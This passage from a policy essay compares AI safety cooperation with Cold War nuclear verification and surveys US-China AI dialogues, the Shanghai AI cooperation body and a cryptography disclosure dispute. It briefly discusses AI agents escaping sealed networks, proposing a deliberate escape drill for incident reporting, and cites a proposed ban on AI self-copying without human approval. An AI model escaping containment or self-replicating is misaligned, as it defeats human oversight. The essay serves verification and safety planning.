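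Rivals also learn from each other without working together. A Chinese researcher can read a British safety paper on the day it comes out, so joint work adds only what the partners don't publish, such as failed attempts and practical tips. A government can also choose to give a rival a safety method. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, these early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

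### Testing a monitoring system before there was a treaty

Cold War scientists faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. In July 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva to discuss how to detect secret underground explosions. The British proposed a network of about 170 monitoring posts on land, but nobody built it. Even with the network, some earthquakes would have looked like possible explosions and needed an inspection. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) gives the Soviet estimate as 20 such events a year and the American one as 100.

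After another meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. Sweden proposed a permanent group, and in July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its early participants included the United States, the Soviet Union, allies of both, and neutral countries. The group met for about four weeks a year, while hundreds of people in the participating countries built stations and tested software.

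The group designed a system with two levels of data. Each station would routinely report a few numbers about every tremor, such as the arrival time and strength of its waves. Participants could ask for the full recording if a tremor looked interesting. *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear* (Dahlman, 2013) describes three large trials.

| Trial | Who took part | Where scientists analysed the data |
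| --- | --- | --- |
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
| 1991 | A similar number | The same three cities and Canberra |
| 1995–2000 | 60 countries, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations | One centre near Washington |

The first trial used only the short reports, many of which travelled over telecommunications lines for weather data. In the second, participants also exchanged full recordings. Most of the signals came from natural earthquakes, so the scientists could practise without discussing their own countries' bombs. For political reasons, the governments limited the group to seismic signals, excluding other evidence such as radioactive gas. Taking part did not commit a government to negotiate a treaty.

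Formal negotiations on the test-ban treaty opened only in 1994, according to the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO. By then, the group had been testing its design for years, and the negotiators finished in 1996. The treaty's monitoring system follows the basic plan the group presented in 1978, and engineers transferred software from the last trial to the data centre in Vienna.

Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, credits its success to a long mandate, stable leadership and a formal link to the negotiating forum, which made it easier for governments to pay for stations. He isn't neutral, but it is hard to see how volunteers could have run such large trials. But the group did not make the negotiations start any sooner. It worked for 18 years before they opened, and AI researchers may not have that long.

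An AI version could start with harmless events too. Staff in each country might deliberately let an agent move from one sealed test network to another, then send a short record of what it did to laboratories in the other countries. The laboratories would try to work out what happened and ask for full logs when they couldn't. They would learn which details an incident report needs, and no country would have to reveal a real security failure.

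### Measuring each other's explosions

American and Soviet scientists later went much further. The two countries had signed a 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it. Three American presidents had maintained that existing remote methods couldn't show for certain whether a Soviet test was over the limit, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

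The Americans preferred to measure the size of a nuclear explosion with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into the ground about 30 feet from the hole that holds the bomb (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Open Nuclear Test Facility to U.S. Scientists*). The shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments record how fast it gets shorter. A larger explosion crushes it faster. The Soviets preferred to work out the size from seismic waves.

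Instead of arguing further, the two governments agreed in December 1987 to compare the methods on real explosions, in what they called the Joint Verification Experiment:

1. In January 1988, specialists from each country visited the other's test site.
2. The Soviets let the Americans bring their own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, so that they could bore the measuring hole to their own standards.
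3. On 17 August, both teams measured an American explosion in Nevada.
4. On 14 September, they measured a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk.

The United States and the Soviet Union each let the other visit its nuclear test site and measure the size of a blast. The Nevada explosion cost $25 million and was held only to test the measuring methods, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The Americans measured the shock wave with a cable placed outside the bomb's hole, so the hosts didn't have to explain how the bomb worked. President Reagan called this method effective and nonintrusive in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988).

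The two countries ratified the treaty in 1990. The leader of the Soviet technical team, Viktor Mikhailov, thought the main result was personal contact with American nuclear physicists, not the measuring procedures. Both sides date the cooperation between their weapons scientists to this experiment, according to *Joint Verification Experiment*, an online history of that cooperation.

van der Vink and Paine are more critical of the talks on verification. They argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then called them a fatal flaw of seismic methods, in order to keep testing. If so, part of what the experiment solved was a political problem that people had presented as a technical one. Governments could do the same with AI, by demanding a perfect way to check data centres before they agree to any limit.

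A similar experiment with compute would be much cheaper. Each country could train a throwaway model on 1,000 chips for a week. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run would take about 2.4 × 10²³ operations and cost roughly $500,000 in chip time, at $3 per chip per hour. Visitors would estimate the size of the run from measurements such as its electricity use and compare their estimate with the host's records. This would test the instruments without exposing a valuable model, but it wouldn't help anyone find an undeclared data centre.

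### Contact between the United States and China

Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common country for American researchers' foreign co-authors, and it still ranked first in 2022, the last year with complete data. But most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author.

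Cooperation in industry shows that spillover can go both ways. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and its former staff helped build China's AI industry. In 2015, a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks, and developers worldwide adopted it.

Scientists also meet unofficially in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed limits that no AI system should cross, including a ban on copying or improving itself without human approval. The 2024 proposal for global funds for safety and verification research came from their meeting in Venice that September. They speak only for themselves and don't run experiments together, but they can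 work out what their governments might accept before any official has to defend it. The company employees who helped draft the Singapore Consensus did something similar.

Official talks have been less regular. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at the time that one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

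The two governments held their first dialogue under this agreement in September, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report that they planned another round for November and a communication channel on AI. In November, Bessent said they were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). These steps would be coordination rather than collaboration, since each country could still test its models alone.

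Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue talks on AI safety are in the United States' interest because they give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. This argument might persuade sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too, and they may decide to say less in the talks.

Holding the dialogue inside trade talks is also risky, because a dispute about tariffs could delay an agreement on how to report an escaped AI agent. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP in May that keeping disputes over chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere.

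### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2025, according to Gokce (2026) in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. It will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system, though UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

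The World AI Cooperation Organization's research role is still vague. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). These aims could cover joint safety research, but they don't include a laboratory or a testing programme. China's most concrete offer at the launch was 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years. The courses could be popular with governments that can't yet test models themselves.

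Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya among the founding members, but not the United States, Britain or any EU country. Joining doesn't seem to mean taking China's side on everything, since the leaders of Kenya and South Africa also signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal in September.

### When a routine test uncovers a secret

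A dispute over cryptography in December 2026 showed how governments treat AI research they consider sensitive. While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The National Security Agency asked them to pause related research and leave such work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. A senior British cybersecurity official publicly confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, so at least one ally knew something about it.

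In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But they restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They did publish the remedy, which is to move quickly to newer encryption standards that don't have these weaknesses. Anthropic had published more theoretical work on cryptography shortly before, so the company was deciding case by case what to release.

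An international body couldn't avoid this problem just by choosing safe subjects. The companies were doing ordinary evaluations of what their models could do before release. A joint team could accidentally find a similar weakness, which it couldn't safely publish. Telling only the member governments would be little better, because some of their intelligence agencies might want to use the weakness before anyone fixed it.

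The body would therefore need a disclosure rule before its staff found anything. It could send every member the warning and the remedy at the same time, and withhold the method until a fixed date. Security researchers often handle software flaws roughly this way. Without a fixed date, members would suspect any government that asked for more time of exploiting the weakness. Replacing encryption can take years, so the delay might have to be much longer than for an ordinary software flaw.

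### Open to everyone, or allies first

At the launch in Shanghai, Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A body open to all states could collect incidents from more places and test models in more languages. Chinese and American scientists could also try to break the same verification tools. But members would have to assume that anything they told the body would reach every other member's government, so few would send it the weights of a private model or a realistic test of whether a model can help with nuclear weapons.

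A group of allies could share more and probably start sooner. It would not have access to everything, as the British institute found when the White House delayed its testing. Forming such a group could also give China a reason to develop separate tests through the organisation in Shanghai. In a few years there might be two sets of results, with neither side accepting the other's.

The International Space Station began as a project of the United States and its allies, and Russia joined in 1993. The Group of Scientific Experts had to include both blocs from the start, because the Soviet Union would hardly have trusted a monitoring system that NATO countries had designed alone. So allies could begin joint research on dangerous AI abilities by themselves, but a project on verification should include Chinese scientists from its first year.

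Countries that both sides trust can make joint research easier. Swedish scientists chaired the seismic group throughout its 20 years, and teams in Stockholm, Moscow and Washington analysed the data. Singapore, which has already brought Chinese and American researchers together, could play a similar part in AI. Kenya is the only country in both the Network of national institutes and the Shanghai organisation. Kenyan staff could run the Network's published tests on open models with partners in Shanghai and report the results to the Network.
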